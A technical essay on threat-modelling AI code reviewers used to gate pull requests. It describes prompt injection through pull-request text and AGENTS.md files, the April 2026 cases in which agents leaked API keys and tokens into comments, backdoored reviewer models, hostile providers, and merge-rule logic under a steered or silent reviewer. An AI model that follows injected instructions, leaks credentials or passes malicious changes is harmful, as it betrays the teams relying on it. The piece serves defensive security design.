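# AI reviewers as an attack surface: advisory output, gating decisions and replaceable model providers

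## What an AI reviewer does and why it needs a threat model

An AI reviewer is a model, usually a large language model, that judges what another AI system has produced or is about to do. Some reviewers comment on code changes. Others screen the commands an agent proposes to run on a developer's machine, or the clicks and form entries of an agent that operates a web browser. All of these systems have a generator, a reviewer and a gate. The generator is the model or agent whose output or proposed action is under review. The gate is the point at which the action goes ahead or stops, and the mechanism that enforces this, such as a setting on a code-hosting platform.

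### A repository with two models

Suppose a software company keeps its code in a shared repository. A coding agent, the generator, writes a change and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposal to add edits to the main copy of the code. Outside contributors can submit pull requests too. A second model, the reviewer, reads the edits, the accompanying description and some of the surrounding code, then posts comments and a verdict. Meanwhile, a server runs the project's automated tests, and a team member may look at the change and approve it. The gate is the merge rule, a setting on the hosting platform that lists the conditions a pull request must meet before the platform merges it into the main copy.

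The company's rule for the gate determines whether the reviewer's verdict affects it. If the rule leaves the verdict out, the verdict is advisory output, which people may read but the platform does not use. Developers often leave such advice unresolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,713 review comments by coding agents, cites earlier work in which roughly 60–70% of model-written comments stayed unresolved. If the rule requires a favourable verdict, the verdict becomes a gating decision, even if the model is exactly the same.

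The merge rule is a deterministic check, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer for the same input. A rule that blocks any pull request whose tests fail is also deterministic. The AI reviewer, by contrast, may pass a pull request once and object to the same one later, and nobody can list in advance the inputs that would change its verdict.

### Why teams add reviewers

The most obvious reason to use an AI reviewer is the volume of code changes. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, reports that developers at Datadog, a monitoring software company, open nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, and that the number is growing as they use coding assistants more. Reviewing each one by hand for ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours a week, the full working time of more than forty people. Datadog built a model-based reviewer that reads every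 change and alerts a security engineer when one looks malicious.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the same pressure over time at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. The volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, stayed flat as a share of the total. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though reverts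 miss many defects. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, so its figures are probably near the upper end of what other firms would see.

Public code shows a similar pattern. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the reviews on 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and 84% had either no review or reviews only by AI agents. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a record, so these figures may understate human review. It is also unclear whether people neglect code because an agent wrote it. In repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was visible on about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's.

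Agents that run commands create a different overload. Many ask the user's permission before they act, and after enough prompts people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) names user review as a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examines. Some users had turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Others could not have made an informed choice because the prompt showed a command but not its effect on their files. Approving a routine-looking command can authorise a script whose contents the user has never seen. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, and *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people approved agents' pull requests more readily as they gained experience with them.

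Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic gives that number as a reason to adopt its own automatic alternative, and most of the prompts probably did concern safe commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. There is still a clear case for using a model as the reviewer, because it doesn't tire and can open the script.

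### What the reviewer adds to the attack surface

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what stands in their way. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system. For the example repository, a sensible starting point is the attacker in *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents in live code-hosting workflows. This attacker is a stranger who cannot write to the main copy of the code, holds no secrets or administrator rights, and can only open a pull request or post a comment, as any member of the public can.

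That describes the attacker's capability, which Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish from the attack surface. NIST defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The company's reviewer enlarged the attack surface without giving the stranger any new capability. Before the company installed it, the description of a pull request was mostly a note to human readers. Now the description is also input to a program that issues verdicts, as is every comment and file in the pull request.

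This is dangerous because of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as instructions. In the example, a contributor could put a passage in a pull request that is aimed at the reviewer rather than the developers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem is hard to remove by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives its instructions and the pull request as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next. David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them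 can manipulate it into using, and doubts that a full fix will ever exist.

An AI reviewer can have considerable privileges. In the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues studied, the agent holds a token, a digital key to the repository. It can run commands on the server that hosts the job, and it posts comments that all contributors see. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to one vendor's agent. Some of these may not be for reviewers or may not accept work from strangers, but the arrangement is clearly not rare. Broad access gives an attacker more to exploit, but it also improves reviews. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reports that a reviewer that could search the whole repository and execute code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one that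 saw only the edits.

The people and programs that act on the reviewer's output are also exposed. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, treats a model that reads input an attacker may control as that attacker's agent, to be trusted no more than the least trusted source it has read. On this view, if the company's coding agent revises its code to suit the reviewer's comments, it has taken instructions from an untrusted source and should be distrusted too. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may start to take a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

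NIST defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and software, that together enforce its security policy. A failure in any of these components can break the policy's guarantee. Suppose the company's policy is that no change reaches the main copy without a person's approval. The TCB then includes the hosting platform, the merge rule and the accounts of the people who may approve changes. The reviewer is outside the TCB as long as its token can neither approve nor merge, because a false verdict might mislead a colleague but could not merge anything by itself. If the company changes the rule to accept the reviewer's approval in place of a person's, the TCB also includes the reviewer, its instructions, its credentials and the provider that serves the model.

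### Accuracy, steering and consequences

People who ask whether an AI reviewer is good may want to know how often it errs, whether an attacker can steer it, or what would happen if an attacker did. People often mistake evidence about one of these questions for evidence about the others.

Accuracy is the easiest to measure. A team collects pull requests that it knows to be malicious or harmless, runs the reviewer on them and counts the errors. The miss rate is the share of malicious pull requests that get a clean verdict. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that the reviewer blocks or, when it only advises, flags. Datadog's early prototypes raised false alarms on more than 10% of changes, and six months of work brought this below 0.03%. For a company with 10,000 pull requests a week, nearly all of them harmless, this would cut false alarms from about 1,000 a week to about three.

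Datadog's miss rate takes some working out. Lamb and colleagues report an accuracy above 99.3% on a test set of several hundred pull requests, but harmless changes dominate that figure. They also give a balanced accuracy, which weights harmful and harmless changes equally, of more than 93.5%. Since

balanced accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false alarm rate) / 2,

the two error rates together come to less than 13%. With so few false alarms, nearly all of that could be misses, so as many as one malicious change in eight may have passed. The same reviewer did catch every malicious commit in a separate collection from known attacks on software packages.

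Designers trade one error against the other on purpose. Trębacz and colleagues accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms, because developers abandon a noisy tool. They want each comment to earn its place by the sum

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where P stands for a probability and C(saved) for the cost that a correct finding avoids; the other two costs are the effort of checking a comment and the damage a wrong one does. This is a sensible sum for an assistant whose comments people check. It fits a gate badly, since silence scores zero in it, and at a gate silence lets the attack through.

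None of these figures shows whether an attacker can steer the reviewer. A test set is fixed, while attackers write their own changes and can try again. If a reviewer missed each variant of an attack with a probability of 13%, independently of the rest, five variants would give the attacker about an even chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Real misses are not independent, and at Datadog the first catch would bring an engineer to look at the account behind it. But an attacker who retries in this way is only relying on luck, whereas a reviewer is compromised, in the sense that matters for security design, when an attacker chooses or strongly steers its verdict or actions, whether through injected text or by some other route. A reviewer can be open to that and still have a very low miss rate on ordinary malicious code. Datadog's own security testers tried to fool its reviewer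 with injections and deception, and the team used the results to improve it, but Lamb and colleagues give no separate miss rate for those attempts.

The harm a steered reviewer can do depends mostly on things outside the model. Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, and they want every vulnerability analysis to cover what authority the model had. In the example repository, a false clean verdict is just a misleading comment if the merge rule doesn't count it, but it lets a backdoor into the product if it is the only approval the rule requires. If the reviewer's token can write to the main copy, the attacker may not need the verdict at all. When Isbarov and colleagues restricted their agents to giving advice, the agents could no longer merge changes on their own, but attacks on their judgement still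 succeeded.

This question of consequences deserves the most attention because it is the one a company can answer for itself. Error rates and resistance to injection change with each new model version, and neither is likely to become perfect. David C's advice is to assume that an attacker who injects a prompt can directly use any tool the model has, to constrain those tools with deterministic safeguards, and to consider leaving language models out of a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The merge rule and the token's permissions are settings, so the company can work out from them, before any attack, the worst that its reviewer could do.

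## The ways a reviewer can be compromised

A reviewer may wrongly pass a pull request because it made a mistake, because someone manipulated it on that pull request, or because someone controls what it does on every pull request. The verdict can look the same in all three cases, but the team needs a different remedy for each.

### Mistakes, manipulation and lasting control

When a reviewer is merely mistaken, nobody has chosen its errors. The team can reduce these errors with a better model or more context, or catch them with automated tests and a colleague who tends to make different mistakes. Measured error rates are a fair guide to how often they will occur, because new pull requests will mostly resemble those in the test set.

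Manipulation barely changes those rates. If the reviewer handles 10,000 pull requests in a week and an attacker steers it on one, its accuracy for the week falls by a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice. To guard against this, the team needs a check that the attacker's text can't influence, such as a rule about which files an outsider may change. If each review starts with no memory, files or credentials left over from the last one, the damage should be limited to that pull request, and the team can discard its verdict and keep the rest.

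To control every verdict, an attacker has to change something that all the reviews share, such as the standing instructions, the model or the service that runs it. Rerunning a suspicious review is then useless, because the same altered component produces the second verdict. The team has to find and restore whatever the attacker changed, revoke the reviewer's credentials and recheck everything the reviewer passed while it was compromised.

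Both kinds of control count as compromise, and the smaller can lead to the larger. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that the security company Snyk analysed under the name Clinejection. Text in an issue, which is a bug report or request that people can post on a repository, steered an AI agent. The attack then reached the workflow that published the software through a shared build cache, and allowed an unauthorised release.

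### The material under review

The easiest way to compromise a reviewer is through the pull request itself, since any stranger can open one on a public repository. The stranger can then influence the verdict and, if the reviewer has tools, how it uses them.

Wang and colleagues looked for this weakness in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. Their program traces whether an outsider's text can reach an AI agent's prompt and affect the agent's actions or a later script. It reported 519 weaknesses in 13,392 workflow files, and the team confirmed 496 as exploitable, about four per hundred files. The team prioritized reporting 187 previously unknown cases. Maintainers had replied about 26 and accepted or fixed 24 by the time the paper appeared.

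Many of these workflows sort bug reports or edit code, so four in a hundred isn't a rate for reviewers. The rate for reviewers may be higher, because the program follows text from titles, descriptions, comments, branch names and commit messages, whereas a reviewer also reads the changed files. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, written for Google's security consultancy Mandiant, advises teams to treat the whole codebase as untrusted input. An attacker can hide instructions in source code comments or in third-party libraries, whose contributors may never have touched the company's repository.

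One control is to restrict who can start the agent. Of the 1,033 ready-made AI components for GitHub Actions that Wang and colleagues examined, only 21 offered an explicit setting for this. Among the ten most widely used, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's had one. Even then, a team can set it to admit everybody, as a workflow in OpenAI's own Codex repository did. The restriction also suits an AI reviewer poorly, because pull requests from strangers most need review. If a maintainer has to request each review by hand, strangers can no longer trigger the reviewer at will, but the model still reads their text once the maintainer asks.

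Teams also commonly tell the model to ignore any instructions it finds. Wang and colleagues don't count this as a safeguard, because the warning is part of the same natural-language input that the attacker is trying to influence. A team can also hide some of the material from the reviewer, but this leaves the reviewer with less context. Even with these measures, the verdict on a hostile pull request isn't dependable, so the most important control is a further check at the gate.

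### Instruction files and the AGENTS.md change

Many AI reviewers load standing instructions from files in the repository, often named AGENTS.md. A company might use such a file to explain its coding conventions or to ask for particular attention to how the code handles passwords. In June 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot code review, its AI reviewer for pull requests, would read an AGENTS.md file at the root of a repository and use the relevant parts in its feedback.

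The announcement did not specify which of a pull request's two branches Copilot would take the file from. The base branch, which in the example is the protected main copy, would receive the edits. The head branch contains the proposed edits, so whoever opens the pull request controls what is in it. An older version of GitHub's documentation gave the base branch as the source of custom instructions. On 17 July, GitHub (2026) switched to the head branch for AGENTS.md, Copilot's own instruction files and agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. The current documentation confirms that when someone proposes to merge a feature branch into main, Copilot follows the instructions in the feature branch.

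GitHub made this change for convenience, so that developers can edit the instructions and see the effect on a review without merging anything. This poses little risk among trusted colleagues. But in a repository that takes public contributions, anyone who opens a pull request can now supply some of the instructions the reviewer uses to judge it.

GitHub's rule change made it easier to manipulate a single review but left lasting control about as hard to get as before. Under the old rule, a stranger who wanted to loosen the reviewer's instructions had to get someone with control over the main branch to merge an edit to the file, which would then have affected every later review. Under the new rule, the stranger only has to open a pull request containing the edit, but it affects only the review of that pull request unless someone merges it.

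Several things limit the danger. GitHub describes the rule without an exception for outside contributors, but the company can decide whether Copilot reviews their work. Copilot doesn't follow every instruction, according to the documentation, and it doesn't support an instruction to block merges. The edit to AGENTS.md also appears among the proposed changes, where a colleague may spot it. The likely harm is therefore that Copilot gives a clean review to code that doesn't deserve one.

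OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends treating such files as security-critical, with explicit approval for every modification and automated checks that flag modifications. Because Copilot reads instruction files from the pull request's head branch, requiring approval at the merge protects all later reviews but comes too late for the one in progress. To protect the current review, the company needs a deterministic check that looks for edits to instruction files and, if it finds any, disregards the AI verdict and sends the pull request to a person. The check must cover every file name that the reviewer recognises, including REVIEW.md, GEMINI.md and CLAUDE.md, which GitHub added to Copilot's list in July.

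A simpler option for a company that runs its own reviewer is to load the instructions from the protected branch and test new ones on a branch that only its staff can write to.

### Tools, credentials and the confused deputy

An attacker who compromises a reviewer that can run commands or use keys can get more than a false verdict. The reviewer can become the kind of deputy David C warns of, whose privileges an outsider uses. The idea of a *confused deputy* dates from 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

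Tymshare had a compiler that kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, and the operating system let it write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to write to the file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and allowed the write, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

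Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. He argues that the code for writing debugging output was not at fault, since it had been correct until someone gave the compiler that licence. Making the compiler refuse certain file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. Tymshare's first fix let a program switch between two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

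Hardy's preferred remedy is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use one supplied by the user to write the debugging output. Users can't supply a capability for a file they have no right to write.

The company's reviewer is in a similar position. It acts with the company's token while it reads a stranger's text, and if it runs a command the stranger wanted, the server checks only the token. The reviewer is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. A programmer can find the lines in a compiler's code that write the statistics and those that write the user's output. Nobody can reliably trace a model's decision to run a command back to the sentence that prompted it, so labelling each action with the right authority won't work. The nearest equivalent to Hardy's remedy is to give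 the review job only the access this review needs, which might be read access to one pull request and permission to comment on it.

Czarniak recommends short-lived tokens that work only for the repository and branch under review, and an isolated container with no special privileges. OWASP advises giving review bots no deployment keys and no write access to secrets. Under these limits, an attacker who fully controls the reviewer can still write a misleading comment but can't reach the company's other code.

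Like a stranger with a pull request, a tool supplier could use this route. Many agents get extra abilities from third-party skills or from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. Czarniak warns that a supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can quietly turn a harmless tool into a malicious one through an update. This would affect every review that uses the tool. A team can limit this risk by keeping a list of approved tools, fixing their versions and checking for changes in their definitions.

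### The credential leaks of April 2026

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed that he had made three vendors' agents on GitHub leak their credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the findings. The attack was a demonstration, and only one of the three agents was a dedicated reviewer.

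Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It could run commands in an environment that held a key to Anthropic's models and a GitHub token, and a stranger only had to open a pull request to expose them. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, both credentials appeared in the reviewer's comment, presented as security findings. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale, and responded by disallowing one of the agent's tools.

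Google's Gemini CLI Action, an agent for routine coding tasks, had access to a key for Google's models and could post on issues. It published the key in an issue comment. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded by adding protective wording to the agent's instructions but did not change its tools.

GitHub's Copilot Agent, a coding agent separate from Copilot code review, was harder to attack because someone at the victim company had to assign it the attacker's issue. The agent could push code to the repository, and it exposed four credentials, including a GitHub token and a token for Copilot's own service. GitHub had protected it with a filter on sensitive settings, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall, but the attack got past all three. GitHub classed the problem as a known architectural limitation. Its March roadmap, which predated the disclosure, included plans for GitHub Actions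 to limit more tightly which jobs receive which secrets and to add a firewall for outgoing traffic.

Guan criticizes these agents for holding powerful tools and secrets in the same place where they read strangers' text. He describes the injected text as "context that the agent is designed to process", so filtering it like malformed input doesn't address the problem. He thinks Anthropic should have granted its reviewer only the tools a security review needs, and that the attack would still work in principle with different wording. That last claim is his judgement, since he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, but it is plausible because neither Anthropic's nor Google's change took the credentials out of the agent's reach.

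A firewall alone wouldn't solve the problem either. In the Copilot case, the credentials left through an ordinary push to GitHub, which the firewall had to permit for the agent to do its job. GitHub has run Copilot code review behind a firewall by default since July, but the firewall must still let the reviewer post its review. Companies that host the review jobs on their own machines don't get the firewall.

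It is safer to keep secrets outside the reviewer's environment. A reviewer needs a key to call its model, but a small program outside that environment can hold the key and attach it to each request, so the model has no secrets to leak. This also prevents a single manipulated review from giving an attacker lasting access, because a stolen key keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it.

Users of the affected tools may not have known they had anything to fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the vendors (Microsoft owns GitHub) published an advisory or assigned the findings a CVE, the public identifier companies use to track known vulnerabilities. The problem came back. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* describes research from August 2026 in which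 a single malicious issue could lead to stolen credentials. This time, all the vendors released mitigations, and Anthropic assigned a CVE.

### The model and its provider

An attacker could instead corrupt the model. Someone who alters its training data or its weights, the numbers learned in training, can change the reviewer's verdicts without putting any instructions in a pull request. They might add a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The reviewer would then behave normally on the company's test set but approve any malicious change that contained the trigger.

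Tampering with the model itself usually takes much more access than opening a pull request. A provider's employee might have that access, as might an intruder who can replace a stored copy of the model. Planting text in public sources that a provider will later use for training requires less access, but the attacker can't be sure that the text will be included or have the intended effect. The reward could be large, because every customer of the model would have the same weakness.

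A company can also open this route to strangers by accident. If it trains a reviewer further on its own past pull requests and comments, anyone who wrote them has contributed training data, so it should choose those examples as carefully as it chooses code. If it runs a downloaded model on its own servers, it can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody has swapped the file since publication, but not that the original training was clean. Tests are unlikely to find a trigger that nobody knows to look for, so the company's main protection is again a gate that doesn't accept the reviewer's approval alone.

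Most companies rent a model, so they send their code to a provider and act on its replies. Someone who controls the provider's service can read whatever the reviewer submits and return any verdict. If the reviewer uses tools, the model's replies also contain the requests to run them, so a hostile reply could make the reviewer run a command on the company's server even if every pull request were harmless.

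This route is open to the provider, its staff, anyone who breaks into its systems, and anyone who takes over a model gateway, the software that routes requests among providers. It is also open to someone who controls the network between the company and the provider if the connection lacks proper encryption and identity checks. Standard encrypted connections protect against the network attacker but not against a dishonest provider. The company should keep the provider's address in settings that a pull request can't change, or an attacker could redirect the reviewer to their own server.

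Someone who can only cut the connection may also benefit if the gate fails open, meaning it lets changes through when the reviewer doesn't respond.

Czarniak recommends agreements that bar the provider from retaining customer data, so that it can't train on proprietary code or newly found vulnerabilities. An honest provider will comply, but the agreement doesn't stop an intruder who breaks into the provider's systems. There is less evidence on attacks through the provider than on injected text, partly because researchers tend to exclude them. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that nobody has compromised the provider, so their 496 cases can't show how likely such a compromise is.

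### The reviewer's own output

Developers, other agents and automated scripts all take in what the reviewer writes, so an attacker who has manipulated the reviewer by another route can use its comments to reach them. A developer may be less wary of advice from the review bot than of the same advice from an unknown contributor. A coding agent that acts on review comments may carry out the attacker's request with permissions the reviewer lacks.

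OWASP and NCC Group both treat one agent's output as untrusted input to the next. The output can also leak secrets, as it did in April. OWASP recommends sanitizing it before display because some links and images can send data elsewhere when a page loads them.

Scripts that act on a model's output need the same caution. Wang and colleagues found that 371 of the 1,033 AI components make the model's output available to later steps in a workflow. In the Codex repository, a model read each new issue and chose labels for it, and an ordinary script applied them. An attacker who steered the model could mislabel an issue, which is a small harm, but the same arrangement is dangerous when the later step merges code or publishes a release.

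If a script accepts only a fixed set of answers, such as "pass" or "object", an attacker can't send it commands through the reviewer's output. The attacker can still obtain a false "pass", so restricting the answers doesn't make the verdict trustworthy. Anthropic similarly says in its support pages that its automated security reviews should complement manual code review, not replace it.

The table gives the worst consequence of each route for a reviewer whose verdict counts at the gate.

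| Route | Attacker | Worst consequence | Limiting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material under review | Anyone who can open a pull request or comment; the author of a library that the project uses | A malicious change passes the gate | A further required check that the same text can't steer |
| Instruction and configuration files | The pull request's author, if the reviewer reads the head branch; otherwise someone who can get an edit merged | Lenient verdicts on one pull request, or on all later ones after a merge | Instructions from the protected branch, or no AI verdict on changes that edit them |
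| Tools and credentials | A stranger who steers the reviewer; the supplier of a third-party tool | Stolen keys, altered code or an unauthorised release | Short-lived access to one repository, with all other secrets out of reach |
| Weights and training data | An insider or intruder at the provider; someone who plants training data | The attacker's choice of verdict whenever a trigger appears, for every customer | A gate that needs more than the reviewer's approval; controlled sources for models and training data |
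| Provider and connection | The provider, an intruder there, or someone who controls the network or gateway | False verdicts on everything, exposure of private code and hostile commands | Encrypted connections, a protected provider address, few tools and a gate that fails closed |
| The reviewer's output | Anyone who has steered the reviewer by another route | A person, agent or script carries out the attacker's request | Fixed answers for scripts; free text treated as untrusted |

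## Degrees of authority, from comment to approval

A company that connects an AI reviewer to its merge rule has to choose among five degrees of authority for the reviewer's verdict.

At the lowest degree of authority, the reviewer only comments, and its verdict is advisory output. With escalation, the reviewer can require approval from an additional person, such as a security engineer. With a veto, it can block a pull request but not authorise one. With required approval, a pull request can merge only after both the reviewer and a person have approved it. With sufficient approval, the reviewer's approval alone meets the approval requirement, so a pull request can merge without approval from anyone on the team.

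Hosting platforms don't always separate these degrees of authority in their settings. GitHub used to offer automatic Copilot reviews only as part of a protection that restricts merging. The standalone rule in GitHub's *Copilot code review* lets a team have every pull request reviewed without adding a condition for merging.

### The merge rule as logic

Let D mean that the deterministic checks, such as tests, have passed, and H that a person other than the author has approved the change. R means that the AI reviewer has approved it, and V that the AI reviewer has vetoed it. The platform permits a merge when the whole expression is true.

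Comment: merge = D and H

Veto: merge = D and H and not V

Required approval: merge = D and H and R

Sufficient approval: merge = D and (H or R)

A veto and a required approval give the same result when the reviewer answers, because it either approves or objects. If the reviewer doesn't answer, it has sent neither an approval nor a veto. The veto rule then lets the pull request through if the tests pass and a person approves, which means it fails open. The required-approval rule blocks the pull request, so it fails closed.

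AI reviewers can fail to produce a review for ordinary reasons. Copilot code review runs on GitHub Actions, and as GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) explains, organizations that have opted out of GitHub's machines must set up their own to get these reviews. Until August 2026, Copilot also had a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines (GitHub, 2026). Under a veto rule, contributors could have avoided the veto by submitting a change that exceeded the limit. According to GitHub, Copilot also doesn't review a pull request again when someone adds commits, unless the team has configured it to.

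An attacker who controls the reviewer can set R and V at will. The comment rule contains neither, so it still requires D and H. Under the veto rule, the attacker can leave V false, which still requires D and H, or make it true, which blocks the merge. The required-approval rule gives the attacker the same two options through R. In both cases the attacker can block pull requests but can't merge one that a person hasn't approved. Under the sufficient-approval rule, the attacker can set R to true, which reduces the expression to D, so a malicious change only has to pass the tests and doesn't need a person's approval.

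Escalation needs two more symbols, E for the reviewer's request for help and S for the approval of a second person:

merge = D and H and (S or not E)

An attacker can suppress the request, but merging still requires D and H. However, many teams would like to save people's time by sending them only the pull requests the reviewer flags. The rule then becomes D and (H or not E). Here "not E" has the same effect as R in a sufficient approval, so an attacker who suppresses the request again needs only D. A crashed reviewer is even worse, because it escalates nothing and every change that passes the tests can merge.

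| Degree | Merge condition | Reviewer silent | Attacker controls the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | D and H | D and H | D and H |
| Escalation to a second person | D and H and (S or not E) | D and H | D and H, with S added if the attacker chooses |
| Veto | D and H and not V | D and H | D and H, or nothing merges |
| Required approval | D and H and R | Nothing merges | D and H, or nothing merges |
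| Sufficient approval | D and (H or R) | D and H | D |

The choice of rule matters even when nobody attacks the reviewer. Suppose a person misses 20% of malicious changes, the reviewer misses 13%, and their errors are independent. Under the comment rule, 20% get through. If the reviewer can veto, only 0.20 × 0.13 = 2.6% get through, because both have to miss the change. If the reviewer's approval is sufficient, 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.20, or about 30%, get through, because one miss is enough. Sufficient approval can therefore weaken the gate even when the reviewer is more accurate than the person.

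The argument for a sufficient approval is that people will read more carefully if they have less to read. In this example, they would have to cut their miss rate from 20% to about 8% just to make review as reliable as it was before. A sufficient approval is easier to justify in a repository that previously required no approval, because D and R is stricter than D alone.

These results assume that H doesn't depend on R, so the person would reach the same decision whatever the reviewer wrote. If people tend to follow the reviewer, H will usually be true when R is, and even the comment rule moves towards D alone. The results also assume that the reviewer can't change the merge rule, alter the tests or approve through a second account.

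### What a compromised veto can still do

An attacker can't use a veto to merge anything, so giving an AI reviewer a veto doesn't expose the main copy of the code to unapproved changes. But an attacker who compromises the veto can stop the company from making changes it needs. They can halt all development or block a single pull request, such as the fix for a vulnerability they are exploiting, which gives them more time to exploit it.

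A complete halt would be obvious within minutes, but a single hostile veto would be much harder to spot because it would look like an ordinary false alarm. Figures from November 2026 in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), a feed that reproduces GitHub's announcements, suggest how many disputed vetoes a team might see. GitHub classes a Copilot finding as critical if it is a concrete problem that developers should fix before merging, which would be a natural threshold for a veto. Copilot's middle service tier, Balanced, produced 0.41 high-severity findings per review. Developers fixed 70% of critical findings before merging and ignored the rest or marked them as wrong.

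At 10,000 pull requests a week, there would be about 4,100 serious findings, and developers would leave about 1,230 of them unfixed. Under a veto, each unfixed finding would become a dispute. The cheaper Lite tier would produce about 2,300 disputes, because it reports more serious findings and developers fix a smaller share of them. Some disputes would be worthwhile, since developers do ignore real bugs, but a team that handles over a thousand a week is unlikely to recognise the one that an attacker caused. The underlying figures come from GitHub, which used an AI agent to assign the severities and judge which findings developers had fixed.

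A team is also likely to get tired of a check that can block its changes. In July 2026, GitHub began adding automatic Copilot reviews to repositories that turned on its Code Quality product. Users objected that this should be their choice, and GitHub switched the reviews off for teams that hadn't changed the settings. This is only weak evidence about vetoes, because the complaint wasn't about false alarms. But those reviews couldn't block anything, and users would presumably have been less patient with reviews that could.

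An attacker can exploit this impatience by causing vetoes until the team disables the reviewer, then submitting the malicious change. If the team removes only the veto, the rule falls back to D and H, which is no worse than having a reviewer that comments. It is more dangerous if someone in a hurry bypasses the whole gate. According to Kertos' *Ensure code owner approval is required for owned code changes*, GitHub administrators can bypass a requirement for approval by the people responsible for a file, unless the company has applied the rule to administrators too. A compromised veto could therefore lead someone to merge a change that no other person had approved, even though the veto can't authorise anything.

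A veto is also safe only if stopping the work does no harm. An unmerged pull request can usually wait. But an agent moving records between two databases may leave both in a bad state if a reviewer stops it halfway, so the reviewer should judge such a job before it starts.

### Appeals, time limits and logged overrides

People need a way round a wrong veto that doesn't remove the other conditions. The simplest is an appeal to a second person, whose approval, S, cancels the veto:

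merge = D and H and (S or not V)

An attacker who vetoes everything now forces the team to get one extra approval per pull request but can't stop its work. The second person should not be the author. The appeal should not rerun the same reviewer, because any text that manipulated it is still in the pull request. For urgent security fixes, the company should name in advance who hears appeals, including at night. Otherwise, the quickest way to merge a fix will be for an administrator to bypass the reviewer.

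A team may prefer a time limit, after which a veto lapses unless a person confirms it. This caps the delay an attacker can cause, but a correct veto also lapses if nobody reads it. Alerting a person at the deadline is safer than releasing the pull request.

A time limit on the reviewer's answer raises a similar problem. According to Releasebot, Copilot's most thorough tier, Max, takes about 12 minutes for a typical review, but one review in ten takes 20 minutes or more. A team that stopped waiting after 20 minutes would miss about a tenth of these reviews. If pull requests pass when no answer arrives in time, the slowest reviews won't count, and those may well be the reviews of the most complicated changes.

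The following rule deals with both a hostile verdict and a missing one:

merge = D and H and (R or S)

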